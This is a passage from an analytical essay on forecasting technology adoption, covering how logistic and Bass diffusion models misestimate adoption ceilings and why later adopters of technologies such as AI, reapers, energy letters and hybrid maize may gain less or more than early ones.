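| 100% | 0.54 | autumn 2029 | 16% | 62% |

The one-year forecasts nearly agree, but the five-year forecasts differ by a factor of three. Curves with lower ceilings have higher speeds because a curve that will flatten soon must start fast to reach the same readings.

Using every round in between does not seem to help in choosing a ceiling. *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, by Dror Poleg, fits two joined straight lines to the old series and finds that growth steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Relative to the level of adoption at the time, that is growth of very roughly 28% a year followed by 60%. Proportional growth can only fall on a logistic curve, so no ceiling lets the curve match those figures, and fitting one would give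 nonsense or an infinite ceiling. Poleg estimated the date of the break from the data and describes the result as exploratory, but the simplest S-curve still seems to describe the early AI data poorly.

A forecaster who overlooks the November 2025 change in the survey question will overestimate how fast adoption is growing. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) cites a rate of 10% in October 2025, under the old wording, and 19.8% in late April 2026, under the new one. With a ceiling of 100%, a logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. It reaches half of all firms by spring 2027 instead of autumn 2029, but most of the apparent speedup comes from the change in wording.

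### Ceilings that drift as the data arrive

The Bass model has the same weakness. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) measured its severity in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, starting from three patterns in published estimates. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters at the last observation. The imitation coefficient, *q*, tended to fall as researchers added later data. It also fell as the estimated ceiling rose, the same trade-off as in the AI table above.

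They refitted the model to twelve innovations as they added later observations. They used nonlinear least squares, which searches for the values of *p*, *q* and *m* that bring the curve closest to the data. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, *q* fell by 10% and *p* rose by 15%. If that average held as adoption continued, a forecaster who estimated a ceiling of 40% when 15% of firms had adopted would raise the estimate to 57% by the time 30% had.

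A real product's ceiling may rise because the product improves, so the twelve innovations alone can't show that the method is at fault. But the estimates drifted by about the same amounts when Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data for which the Bass model was correct and the ceiling never moved, which shows that the method itself is biased. The bias depended on how noisy the data were, how few points there were and how far adoption still was from the true ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing, the method can put *m* 20% too low, so that a true ceiling of 60% comes out as 48%. It can also put *p* 20% too low and *q* 30% too high. For a technology at an earlier stage than the products marketers usually study, the error could well be larger.

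They attribute the trouble to ill-conditioning: the data vary too little for the number of parameters, so many combinations of parameter values fit almost equally well. Leaving out population growth, prices, advertising or differences between buyers can push the estimates the same way, which is a reason to use a more realistic model. But when they added free parameters to the models for six innovations, the drift got worse, because an extra parameter adds another way to fit the same few points.

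Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that estimated ceilings can drift up or down as data come in. A forecaster therefore cannot correct every early estimate by raising it. The direction depends on skew, the lopsidedness of the curve of new adopters around its peak. The estimated ceiling rose for products whose curve was skewed further left than a Bass curve and fell for those skewed further right. Their technical appendix lists the estimates for twelve innovations, including these five.

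| Innovation | Readings used | First estimate of ceiling | Last estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners | 11, rising to 18 half-years | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Clothes dryers | 25, rising to 29 years | 22.9% | 27.8% |
| Color television | 12, rising to 17 years | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| Ultrasound | 11, rising to 14 years | 100% | 80.1% |
| Air conditioners | 32, rising to 35 years | 28.6% | 22.5% |

Between the first estimate and the last, the estimated ceiling rose for seven of the twelve innovations and fell for five. A forecaster looking at CT scanners a year after new adoptions peaked would have expected adoption to stop at 30%, and three and a half years later would have expected 41%. All twelve first estimates used data from after the peak, when the curve had already begun to bend and the ceiling was easier to estimate than it would have been earlier.

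Bemmaor and Lee also tested a more flexible model, which lets people differ in their propensity to buy and includes the Bass model as a special case. Averaged over the real products, its errors were 8% smaller than the Bass model's one period ahead but 17% larger three periods ahead. One series, hybrid corn from a 1943 study, accounts for the whole reversal, and the flexible model beat the Bass model three periods ahead in six of the other eight. The average therefore gives only limited support to Van den Bulte and Lilien's warning about extra parameters. Extra flexibility often helps but occasionally fails badly, and the forecaster can't tell beforehand which will happen.

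The margins of error that the software reports offer little protection. Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, found in simulations that standard ways of estimating the model often seriously overstate the precision of the results. Some researchers don't estimate curves from early data at all. Fok and Franses (2005), in *Modeling the diffusion of scientific publications*, applied a Bass-type model to citations of econometrics articles but left out articles published after 1995, because citations usually peak five to seven years after publication and estimates made before the peak are very inaccurate.

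### Solar panels and AI agents

Forecasters still have trouble estimating where adoption will level off. Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, fitted a logistic curve to home solar installations in Catalonia from June 2016 to May 2024 and estimated a ceiling of 118,600, with a standard error of 1,200. They describe this as only 6% above the 112,086 installations already on the register and conclude that growth is close to saturation. However, the 112,086 include commercial systems, and they fitted the curve to the 102,858 residential ones. The ceiling should be compared with the residential total, which it exceeds by about 15%.

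This fit is much better founded than one to AI data, because new installations had peaked in January 2023, 16 months before the data end. When the researchers removed the latest months and refitted the curve, the estimates became stable only if the remaining data extended past the peak. Estimates from shorter series were biased in the opposite direction from those Van den Bulte and Lilien had reported, which is less surprising given Bemmaor and Lee's work.

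Even so, the standard error of 1% covers only the scatter of the points around a logistic curve, not the possibility that adoption follows a different curve. Installations ran ahead of the fitted curve in late 2022 and early 2023, when subsidies were available and electricity was expensive, and fell back later. Some of the slowdown that looks like saturation may come from the end of that boost. The estimated ceiling is also only about 12% of the region's residential buildings, so a shortage of roofs can't explain it.

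Solar adoption in Catalonia had already produced one misleading ceiling. A logistic curve fits the first wave, from 2013 to 2015, remarkably well and levels off at 41.8 ± 0.4 installations. Almost nobody installed panels for the next nine months, during a public row over a tax on solar power, so a forecaster in early 2016 would have had a complete S-curve, including its inflection point. Eight years later there were over 100,000 installations. The true ceiling had risen in the meantime, and no amount of data on the first wave could have shown that it would.

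Fits to AI data disagree far more. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses a logistic adoption curve for AI agents, systems that carry out whole workflows on their own, to project how exposed 236 occupations are. It compares its chosen adoption speed for the San Francisco Bay Area with speeds from three other sources. A logistic curve with speed *k* takes 4.39/*k* to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, so the speeds can be compared as lengths of time.

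| Source of the speed | *k* per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US job postings that mention AI (Indeed, 2019–2026) | 0.13 | 34 |
| Companies using any AI (McKinsey survey, 2017–2025) | 0.25 | 18 |
| Gupta and Kumar's value for the Bay Area | 0.85 | 5 |
| Business software with AI agents built in (Gartner projection) | 2.1 | 2 |

The midpoints are just as far apart. The job postings give 2030, while Gupta and Kumar chose spring 2024 for the Bay Area. The job-postings curve fits badly, explaining 39% of the variation, and the survey curve explains 70% but is fitted to only nine annual points. The Gartner figure of 2.1 comes from a forecast rather than a fitted curve. Gartner expects the share of applications with agents to rise eightfold in a year, from under 5% to 40%, and 2.1 is the natural logarithm of eight. This calculation assumes that growth doesn't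 slow at all, even at 40%.

Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that these sources measure different things, so the speeds needn't match. For the same reason, none of them is much evidence of how fast the thing being forecast will spread. When Gupta and Kumar varied only the speed, from 0.40 to 1.20 for the Bay Area, the share of occupations passing their threshold for moderate risk by 2027 rose from 2.5% to 87.3%. They kept the ceiling at 92%, a figure they had chosen by judgment from the region's mix of industries. In a separate test, changing the ceiling by 10% changed projected adoption by exactly 10%.

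### Customers who leave

The Bass model's assumption that nobody drops out distorts the ceiling for subscription services, in a way that more data can't cure. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, added a dropout rate, *δ* (delta), to the Bass equation. With *N* current subscribers and *m* potential ones,

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=p(m-N)+\frac{q(1-\delta)N}{m}(m-N)-\delta N$$

The first two terms are people joining, either independently or because of the subscribers who stayed. The last term is people leaving, who go back into the pool and may rejoin later. Growth stops when joiners and leavers balance, and that happens before everyone in the pool has subscribed. When *p* is small, the level is close to

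$$m\left(1-\frac{\delta}{q(1-\delta)}\right)$$

For cable television in the United States, Libai and colleagues put the dropout rate at 16.5% a year and estimated *q* at 0.404. At those values, subscriptions level off at about 51% of the potential market. The standard Bass model leaves out dropout, so it would treat that level as the whole potential market.

| US service | Dropout rate per year | Ceiling from the Bass model | Potential market allowing for dropouts | Shortfall |
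|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phones | 8% | 209 million | 255 million | 18% |
| Cable television | 16.5% | 75 million | 145 million | 48% |
| Online banking | 16% | 43 million | 55 million | 22% |

The Bass model's figure can be right as a forecast of subscriptions if the dropout rate stays the same, but it is not the number of people who could ever want the service. Libai and colleagues calculate that reducing dropout in online banking from 16% to 5% would bring in about 8.9 million more subscribers, with no change in the potential market.

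Forecasters can't work out the dropout rate from the total number of subscribers alone. The curve with dropouts has exactly the same mathematical form as the ordinary Bass curve, only with different values of *p*, *q* and *m*. Fitting the curve gives three values, but the model with dropouts has four parameters, so the dropout rate has to come from another source. Libai and colleagues took it from company and industry reports.

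The BTOS rate can't show how many firms stop using AI either. Suppose 80% of firms would use AI under the right conditions, *q* is 0.6 and one user in five stops each year. Adoption then levels off at about 47%. If only one in ten stops, it levels off at about 65%. Two forecasters could agree on how many firms AI suits and still disagree by 18 points on the ceiling, and they could not tell from the published rate who was right. They would need to follow the same firms from one survey to the next.

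### What a forecaster can still do

Defenders of curve fitting usually argue that few decisions depend on the ceiling. A company planning next year's capacity needs next year's figure, and the three AI curves fitted earlier, with ceilings of 20%, 40% and 100%, all give between 13% and 16% for August 2026. Errors in the speed and the ceiling largely cancel over short periods because the curves all have to pass through the latest readings. This is a good defence of forecasts about a year ahead, but curves can diverge quickly after that. The two curves in the first table were 0.7 points apart in year 3, 2.5 points apart in year 4 and 7.5 points apart in year 5.

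A short horizon doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fits a Bass model to early solar adoption and tests it on later quarters. The model's forecasts of new adopters missed by 47% on average, while those from a model of individual households' decisions missed by 16%. The researchers attribute the Bass model's errors to the early data, which did not yet have an S-shape to fit. Forecasting new adopters is also harder than forecasting the total, because the total includes everyone who adopted earlier.

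Outside information can help with longer-range forecasts. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from before the midpoint of a logistic whose true ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the speed, and 1.04 when they supplied the true speed. These results probably make the method look better than it is, because they began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The middle of that range is 1, so a forecaster with no data would also have got the right answer on average. The estimates from single runs were far more uncertain than the averages. Borrowing a speed from past technologies is useful, but it won't make up for poor early data.

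Early data can sometimes set a lower limit on the ceiling. On a logistic curve, growth is fastest at half the ceiling, so if adoption is still accelerating, the ceiling is more than twice the current level. The BTOS rate was already above 20% in late June 2026, and it rose faster from then until early October than it had in the previous seven months. If the curve is symmetric, the ceiling for American firms is probably near 50% or higher. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating early estimates as lower bounds unless there is reason to think growth will stop abruptly. However, the symmetry is an assumption, and growth can stop very abruptly, as the solar tax in Catalonia shows.

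Forecasters can use analogies to set the ceiling. By one rule of thumb, a logistic forecast becomes reliable once adoption passes a third of the ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that the rule helps only if the forecaster knows the ceiling from independent evidence. Griliches had such evidence for hybrid corn because he could estimate how much farmers in each state stood to gain from it. The equivalent for AI would be a measure of how much the firms that haven't adopted it would gain.

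## The case that later adopters will gain less

No survey measures what firms without AI would gain from it, so forecasters tend to assume they would gain as much as current users have. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, names this assumption as one reason forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of ten. The objection is that firms choose when to adopt, and those with the most to gain have the most reason to adopt early. Early results would then come from the firms that gain the most, and the average gain would fall as other firms adopted AI.

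### Reapers

In the mid-1960s the economic historian Paul David wanted to know why farmers in the American Midwest had taken so long to buy the mechanical reaper, which cut grain with much less labor. Griliches and Mansfield had treated a new technology as worth about the same to every potential user in an area or industry, so they explained late adoption by how long people took to hear of it or trust it. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls looking for an explanation that would hold even if every farmer already knew all about reapers.

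He found one in the size of farms. A reaper was a fixed cost, so it paid only above some minimum acreage. If it cost $30 a year to own and saved 75 cents an acre in wages, it would pay on any farm with more than 40 acres of grain. Halving the annual cost or doubling wages would lower the minimum to 20 acres. Farmers with the most grain bought first, and smaller farms followed as reapers became cheaper relative to labor and McCormick improved his original 1834 design, so small farmers who waited may have been right to.

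David generalized the idea in a 1969 paper, and economists now call the result a threshold model. Firms differ in what they would gain from a technology or in what adopting it would cost them, and each adopts once its benefit exceeds its cost. No firm has to learn from another. Hall explains in *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004) that adoption still follows an S-curve if benefits cluster around a middle value while the cost falls. The few firms with unusually large benefits adopt first, then the many in the middle, and finally those with the smallest benefits.

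Karshenas and Stoneman's *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, which builds on David's model and on 1979 work by Davies, gives the exact rule for adopting. The extra profits must be worth at least the price, and the firm must not do better by waiting. A firm that expects a large price cut next year may hold off even though the technology would already be profitable, so its benefit when it adopts can be well above the price. Waiting matters less for AI software that firms rent by the month, because a firm that subscribes today also gets next year's lower price.

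### Ten firms and a falling price

In a simple example, ten firms would gain $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 and so on down to $1,000 a year from a technology. Each would pay the same annual price and have no other costs. The price starts above $10,000 and falls.

| Price | Firms that adopt | Average gain of adopters | Gain of the next firm | Average gain of all firms still outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
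| 9.5 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 7.5 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At a price of 5.5, half the firms have adopted, and they gain 8 on average. A forecaster who expects the other half to gain as much predicts a total gain of 80. The true total is 55, because the other five firms add 15 rather than 40. The forecast is 45% too high, even though every measurement behind it was correct and all ten firms adopted as predicted.

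Adopters' average gain falls slowly, from 10 to 6, because it still includes the early firms with large gains. The gain of the marginal adopter, the next firm that will join if the technology gets slightly cheaper, falls from 9 to 1. This gain is the one that matters for predicting what further adoption will add. A yearly survey of users would show the decline late and understate it.

If firms adopt as soon as their gain exceeds the price, a price cut brings in firms whose gains lie between the new price and the old one. When the price falls from 7.5 to 5.5, the firms that join gain 7 and 6. In this model, then, a technology that spreads because it is getting cheaper is reaching firms that value it less. This may not hold for a technology that spreads because it is getting better, since every firm's gain may be rising at once.

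### The same curve, two forecasts

In the Mansfield and Bass models, late adopters needn't differ from early adopters in any way that affects how much they gain, so early gains are a fair guide to later ones. In the threshold model, early adopters gain more than later ones, so a forecast based on their gains will be too high. All three models produce an S-curve, so a forecaster can't tell from the curve alone which one applies.

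Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, proposes using data on how much adopters use a technology to tell whether those who benefit most adopt first or adoption spreads by word of mouth. He assumes that potential users differ in how heavily they would use it and that their benefit is proportional to their use. If those who benefit most adopt first, average use per adopter falls steadily as the technology spreads. If adoption spreads by word of mouth, adopters at any date are a representative sample of everyone who will ever adopt, so average use stays the same.

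Both predictions change if the technology becomes more useful as more people have it, as a fax machine does. Average use then rises and later falls under sorting by benefit, but keeps rising under word of mouth. Cabral tried the test on American fax machines from the mid-1960s to 1990 and found that pages per machine rose and then fell, which fits sorting by benefit. But offices shared the early machines, and he notes that the number of people per machine probably fell as prices dropped. Use per person may therefore have risen throughout, which would fit word of mouth.

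Karshenas and Stoneman tested the explanations against each other on the spread of computer-controlled machine tools among British engineering firms. They found strong evidence that a firm's own characteristics affected when it adopted, as the threshold model implies, and that adoption spread by a kind of learning. They found little support for two other reasons latecomers might gain less, which are that prices fall as rivals adopt, leaving less profit for the next firm, and that early adopters take the best locations and the skilled workers. They had data on when firms adopted but not on how much they gained.

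### Gains at the margin

In the ten-firm example, the firms that expect to gain most adopt first, a pattern known as selection on gains. Economists use the medical term "treatment" for anything a person or firm takes up, whether a drug or a software package. The marginal treatment effect is the gain of firms that are just undecided about adopting at a given price. The local average treatment effect is the average gain of firms that adopt because of a particular change, such as a price cut or a training subsidy. It leaves out firms that would have adopted anyway and firms that still do not adopt.

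Let *u* be a firm's place in the queue, from 0 for the keenest to 1 for the most reluctant, and MTE(*u*) the marginal treatment effect at that place. Suppose a push raises the share of adopters from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and the average gain across all firms, with non-adopters counted as zero, rises from *Y*₁ to *Y*₂. The local average treatment effect, LATE, is

$$\text{LATE}=\frac{1}{p_2-p_1}\int_{p_1}^{p_2}\text{MTE}(u)\,du=\frac{Y_2-Y_1}{p_2-p_1}$$

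The integral averages the gains of the firms between the two places in the queue. The fraction on the right gives the same number from two changes a researcher can observe, in the overall average and in the share of adopters. When the price in the example falls from 7.5 to 5.5, the share rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the average gain across all ten firms rises from 2.7 to 4.0. The fraction is 1.3/0.2, or 6.5, which is the average of the two new adopters' gains, 7 and 6. Selection on gains means MTE(*u*) falls as *u* rises.

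Agyekum proposes to apply this fraction to Canadian firms, grouped by how much of their staff's work before ChatGPT appeared was work that generative AI can do. If the fraction falls from each group to the next, the firms being drawn into adoption gain less than those that adopted before them. So far Agyekum has tested the full framework only on 20,000 artificial firms with diminishing gains built in, and it detected the decline. The fraction is unreliable where adoption barely differs between groups, because its denominator is then close to zero. It is also wrong if having staff whose work AI can do affects productivity in some way other than through the use of AI.

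### A letter about electricity

The best evidence that early results can mislead in this way comes from Opower, an American company that mailed households a two-page report comparing their electricity use with that of 100 neighbors in similar-sized homes and giving tips for saving energy. It worked through local electricity companies, nearly all of which withheld the reports from a random group of customers. By February 2013, 111 of these randomized trials had covered 8.6 million households and 58 electricity companies. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott 2015) examined how well the first ten trials could predict the rest.

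Most forecasters would be glad to have ten trials covering about 508,000 households around the country. Allcott also had data on each household, including the size and age of the house, how it was heated, and whether it had a pool. He used these data in two ways to adjust for differences between the early and later sites. One method gave extra weight to early households that resembled the later ones. The other estimated how the saving varied with each characteristic and applied the result to the later sites' averages.

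| | Electricity saved in the first year |
|---|---|
| First 10 trials, measured | 1.7% |
| Next 101 trials, predicted by reweighting households | 1.67% |
| Next 101 trials, predicted from household characteristics | 1.92% |
| Next 101 trials, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, or about one-third and one-half of the true effect, respectively. For a national program, they would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The decline also continued, with the 46 sites that started after January 2012 saving 1.05% on average.

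Savings fell partly because many electricity companies deliberately began with their heaviest users, who had more to cut, and extended the program to other customers later. Each new group within a company saved about 0.09 points less than the one before. Most of the differences between companies were not deliberate. Opower's founders had approached 50 to 100 companies to sign up the first ten, and neither side knew much about where the letters would work best. But companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more willing to try a conservation program, and their customers were also more willing to save electricity when a letter suggested it. Investor-owned companies mostly waited for early results and for states to tighten their conservation rules. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted their supplier less.

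The household data did not fix the error because they left out much of what made the early sites different. Floor area and heating, for example, do not show whether the letter comes from a cooperative or a shareholder-owned company. Homes with electric heating saved about a percentage point more than others, and they made up 36% of homes at the later sites against 12% at the early ones, so the method wrongly predicted larger savings at the later sites. Across the 101 sites, predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated. Allcott then used facts about the companies and their areas instead, which explained just under a third of the decline over time. He concluded that even all 111 trials might give a biased forecast for the country.

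The size of the error may not carry over to AI, because a letter is not a general-purpose technology, but the case isolates the problem unusually well. The letters hardly changed from site to site, and the random control groups make each site's result trustworthy. Households didn't sign up for the program, so the selection came entirely from the companies' decisions. Similar selection can occur when an AI developer runs a trial with a willing client. A company that agrees to measure the effect of its software probably has better data and more interested managers than one that doesn't reply to the developer's request.

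Allcott also describes two large trials in the 1990s that tested surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The surgery did well, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that some patients there might have been better off with drugs.

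### AI in American factories

The closest evidence on AI itself comes from manufacturers before generative AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, in which 22.8% used AI in 2021. The AI was software that learns from data to schedule production, spot defects, predict breakdowns or forecast sales. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by the same team, measures its effect on productivity.

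One study scored each plant on an index of AI use and compared plants with similar size, equipment, management and other technology. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index was 1.33% less productive on average. The plants chose their own level of AI use, and the average may combine gains at some plants with losses at others.

To estimate the effect on marginal adopters, McElheran and colleagues needed something that led some plants to use more AI without affecting productivity in any other way. They used managers' answers to a question about what had prevented or delayed AI use. Plants whose managers did not cite a lack of AI expertise used more AI, and the researchers argue that this expertise had little to do with how well a factory otherwise ran, since most managers had taken their jobs years earlier. This method gives a productivity loss of about 44% for a one-standard-deviation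 rise in AI use.

They warn against reading 44% as the effect of AI on factories in general. The figure is a local average treatment effect for the plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a larger company and to use cloud computing, so they probably had uses for AI. But they were 60% less likely to be highly digitized, so they had less data to train an AI system on. Plants with good data and a strong reason to use AI would have adopted it anyway, hiring experts if necessary, so the estimate doesn't cover them.

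The gap between 1.33% and 44% looks like selection on gains, but some of it probably has other causes. If the survey measures AI use badly, the simple comparison understates any effect, and the second method corrects for that. But the second method estimates a local average treatment effect by dividing by the change in adoption, so a small change magnifies any error. Expertise raised AI use by only about 8%, apparently meaning 8% of a standard deviation, and dividing by 0.08 multiplies errors by about twelve. If managers who saw no lack of expertise ran plants that were even 1% less productive for some unrelated reason, that alone would add around 12 points to the estimated loss. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks for such a reason. In one, they looked at two groups of plants where expertise did not raise AI use, and found no clear link between expertise and productivity there either.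 The checks make a loss for marginal adopters believable, but a figure as large as 44% still deserves caution.

The losses were much worse at plants at least 25 years old, where the same method gives a fall of 68%. Roughly half of that fall came from old plants dropping management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. A separate comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 found a productivity gain among younger firms. Older plants were also somewhat less likely to use AI. If the firms still without AI are mostly established ones with routines to disrupt, a forecast based on young adopters will overstate what later adopters will gain.

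Some early adopters recovered from their initial losses, a pattern that economists call a J-curve. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. Greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over those four years, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. These figures leave out firms that closed before 2021, so they overstate how well the typical early adopter did. They also cover only firms that had adopted AI by 2017, when very few had. It is not known whether the marginal plants of 2021 recovered.

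This evidence comes from systems that factories had to build into their production lines. A chatbot subscription costs far less to try and disrupts far less if it fails, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to the effects of generative AI. The direction of the effect is more relevant, especially for AI agents, which also need good data and changes to established routines.

### Easy tasks first

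The economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a similar conclusion by looking at tasks instead of firms. In a 2024 estimate, he multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI can profitably do by the average saving on each task. According to Agyekum's summary, he finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, would rise by well under 1% over ten years.

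Acemoglu thinks that even this may be too generous, because AI takes over easy-to-learn tasks first and the early evidence comes from those tasks. A task is easy to learn if there is a clear measure of success, as when a customer's problem is either solved or not. It is hard to learn if the right answer depends on the situation and nobody can readily score the result, as in deciding whether to close a branch. A task that is hard for people can still be easy for AI to learn. Proving a theorem is hard for nearly everyone, for example, but a proof can be checked.

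Suppose AI can do tasks that account for 5% of the economy's costs, and trials on easy tasks find savings of 15%. The forecast saving for the whole economy is then 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%. If half of those tasks are hard ones where AI saves only 5%, the average saving is 10% and the forecast falls to 0.5%. The best-known experiments come from fairly contained work such as customer support, writing and consulting assignments. Agyekum notes that gains in such studies can turn negative on tasks that the technology does not do well.

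Acemoglu's argument applies to current users as much as to later adopters. A software company that has already automated its easy tasks will gain less from the next ones, even if no other firm ever adopts AI. A restaurant that starts using AI in 2027 will begin with its own easy tasks, such as answering emails and drafting menus, and may save as much on each as earlier adopters did. It will probably gain less overall because it has fewer easy tasks than they had. Some hard tasks also become easy as models improve, so a forecast that sorts tasks using early experiments can go out of date quickly.

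### When the argument holds

The ten firms all faced the same cost. Real firms also have to train staff, clean up their records and rearrange work, and these costs vary between firms. A firm adopts when its benefit minus its own costs exceeds the price, so the first adopters are the firms whose benefits most exceed their own costs. They may have large benefits, or they may find adoption easy.

How much less later adopters gain depends on whether benefits or costs vary more between firms. If costs are the same for everyone, a firm one unit ahead in the queue has a benefit one unit larger. If costs are unrelated to benefits and vary as much, its benefit is on average only half a unit larger, so early results overstate later ones by much less. If unrelated costs vary twice as much as benefits, the difference is a fifth of a unit. Where costs and benefits rise together, later adopters can even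 gain more than early ones, because a hospital with much to gain may also have the most records to connect and the most rules to satisfy. Average gains are sure to fall only if benefits vary more than costs.

Whether later adopters gain less also depends on the unit in which the benefit is measured. The reaper saved the same 75 cents per acre on every farm, and large farms adopted it first because they had more acres. A forecaster could have accurately applied the savings per acre on large farms to small ones, at least before subtracting the cost of the machine. Large American firms may lead in using AI partly for the same reason, because they get a similar saving per worker across more workers. If so, the gain per worker need not fall much as smaller firms adopt AI, although the gain per firm will.

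There is little evidence on whether benefits or costs vary more. In the 2021 survey of factories, 43% of managers said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 28% had trouble finding a use for it, and 12% cited a lack of expertise. A plant that could not find a use for AI would probably gain little from adopting it, but one that could not afford it might gain as much as any early adopter once the price fell. However, some managers who cited cost may have meant that AI was not worth the money to them, and the survey does not distinguish them from managers who could not afford it.

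## The case that later adopters will gain as much or more

Early gains are a weaker guide to later ones if the barriers to adoption vary more between firms than the gains do. Early gains can even be smaller than later ones if the firms with the most to gain also face the highest barriers. Some of these barriers aren't financial. A small firm may have nobody who can set up the software, and some people dislike working with a chatbot, even one that would save them hours.

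### Five firms with costs of their own

Suppose five firms face the same price, but each also has its own cost of adopting, which is higher for firms with larger gains. The figures are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Firm | Gain | Own cost | Highest price it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| E | 12 | 9 | 3 |

As the price falls, A adopts first and E last. At a price of 5.5, A and B have adopted, and they gain 8.5 on average. A forecaster who expects the other three to gain the same average amount predicts a total of 42.5. The true total is 50, so the forecast is 15% too low.

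The answer changes if the forecaster subtracts each firm's own cost. A and B then keep 6.5 on average, which implies a total of 32.5 for the five firms, but the true total is 25. In a threshold model where firms judge their gains correctly, later adopters always gain less after costs, which is why they adopt later. They can gain more only before costs. A trial that times people working with and without AI measures the gain before most of these costs, so early trials can understate what later adopters will gain on the same measure.

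The distinction matters most when a cost can fall sharply. If a supplier built AI into the records software that firm E already uses, and E's cost dropped from 9 to 1, then E, which has the largest gain of the five firms, would move from last to first in the order of adoption.

### Hybrid maize in Kenya

*Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2011) describes farmers in much the same position as firm E. The technology is again hybrid corn, this time in Kenya. Trials at Kenyan research stations had shown that hybrid seed and fertilizer could raise yields by 40 to 100%, but many farmers didn't use them. In Suri's sample, 66% of households planted hybrids in 1997 and 60% in 2004. Lack of information can't explain this, because the seed had been on sale since the 1960s and about 90% of the households had tried it at some point.

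Suri's 2009 working paper describes the method in detail. The survey followed just over 1,200 households, and at least 30% of them switched into or out of hybrids between rounds. Suri wrote the gain of farmer *i* from hybrid seed, as a proportion of yield, as

$$\text{gain}_i=\beta+\phi\theta_i$$

Here *β* is the average gain, and *θᵢ* (theta) is the part of the farmer's productivity whose value depends on the seed. The logarithm of yield includes *θᵢ* with ordinary seed and (1 + *φ*)*θᵢ* with hybrid. Anything that helps equally with both seeds, such as general skill, cancels out of the gain. If *φ* (phi) is negative, farmers with a low *θᵢ*, who do worse with ordinary seed, gain more from switching. Suri estimated *φ* by comparing yields across households with different histories of hybrid use, and found it negative.

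The average gain from planting hybrids was about 60%, but it varied widely. Farmers who planted hybrids in every round gained substantially, while those who switched in and out gained roughly nothing. The largest estimated gains, about 150%, were for the farmers who never planted hybrids during the survey, about a fifth of the sample.

Most of these farmers lived far from suppliers. The government set one seed price for the whole country, so sellers earned nothing extra by serving remote areas. In 1997, households that didn't use hybrids lived an average of 9.4 km from the nearest fertilizer seller, compared with 4.7 km for those that did. Farmers also had to buy new hybrid seed every season to keep its advantage. Estimated gains were higher where roads, public transport and suppliers were further away, but were not strongly linked to access to credit. Once Suri accounted for the cost of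 reaching the seed, staying with ordinary seed looked rational.

Which Kenyan farmers would adopt next therefore depended on what changed. The farmers who switched in and out responded to small changes in cost or supply, so a modest discount would mostly have attracted people with little to gain. A new shop in a remote district could have reached those with the most to gain. Suri estimated a gain of 150% or more for farmers whose choice depended on the distance to a fertilizer seller. But roads and shops cost money, and Suri did not have the data to calculate whether building them would be worthwhile.

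The figure of 150% is the least secure part of the study, because nobody observed those farmers' yields with hybrid seed during the survey. Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, argues that the method breaks down if hybrids cost more to grow, because it assumes that general skill doesn't affect the choice of seed. A 60% increase gives more extra bushels to a farmer with a large harvest, while the extra fertilizer costs the same per acre, so skilled farmers are more likely to adopt. In Suzuki's simulations, the estimates were accurate for farmers who switched but severely biased for those who always or never used the new technology. Suri's results were also clearest without two of the 22 districts, where many adults had died between the surveys. A separate estimate, based on distance to a seller, supports the high figure, but it could also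 be wrong if remote farms differ in soil or climate.

Kenya is still a plausible case of large gains for late adopters. But its price was fixed, which left sellers no reason to serve the customers who were hardest to reach, and few markets for AI share that feature.

### Beginners gain most in customer support

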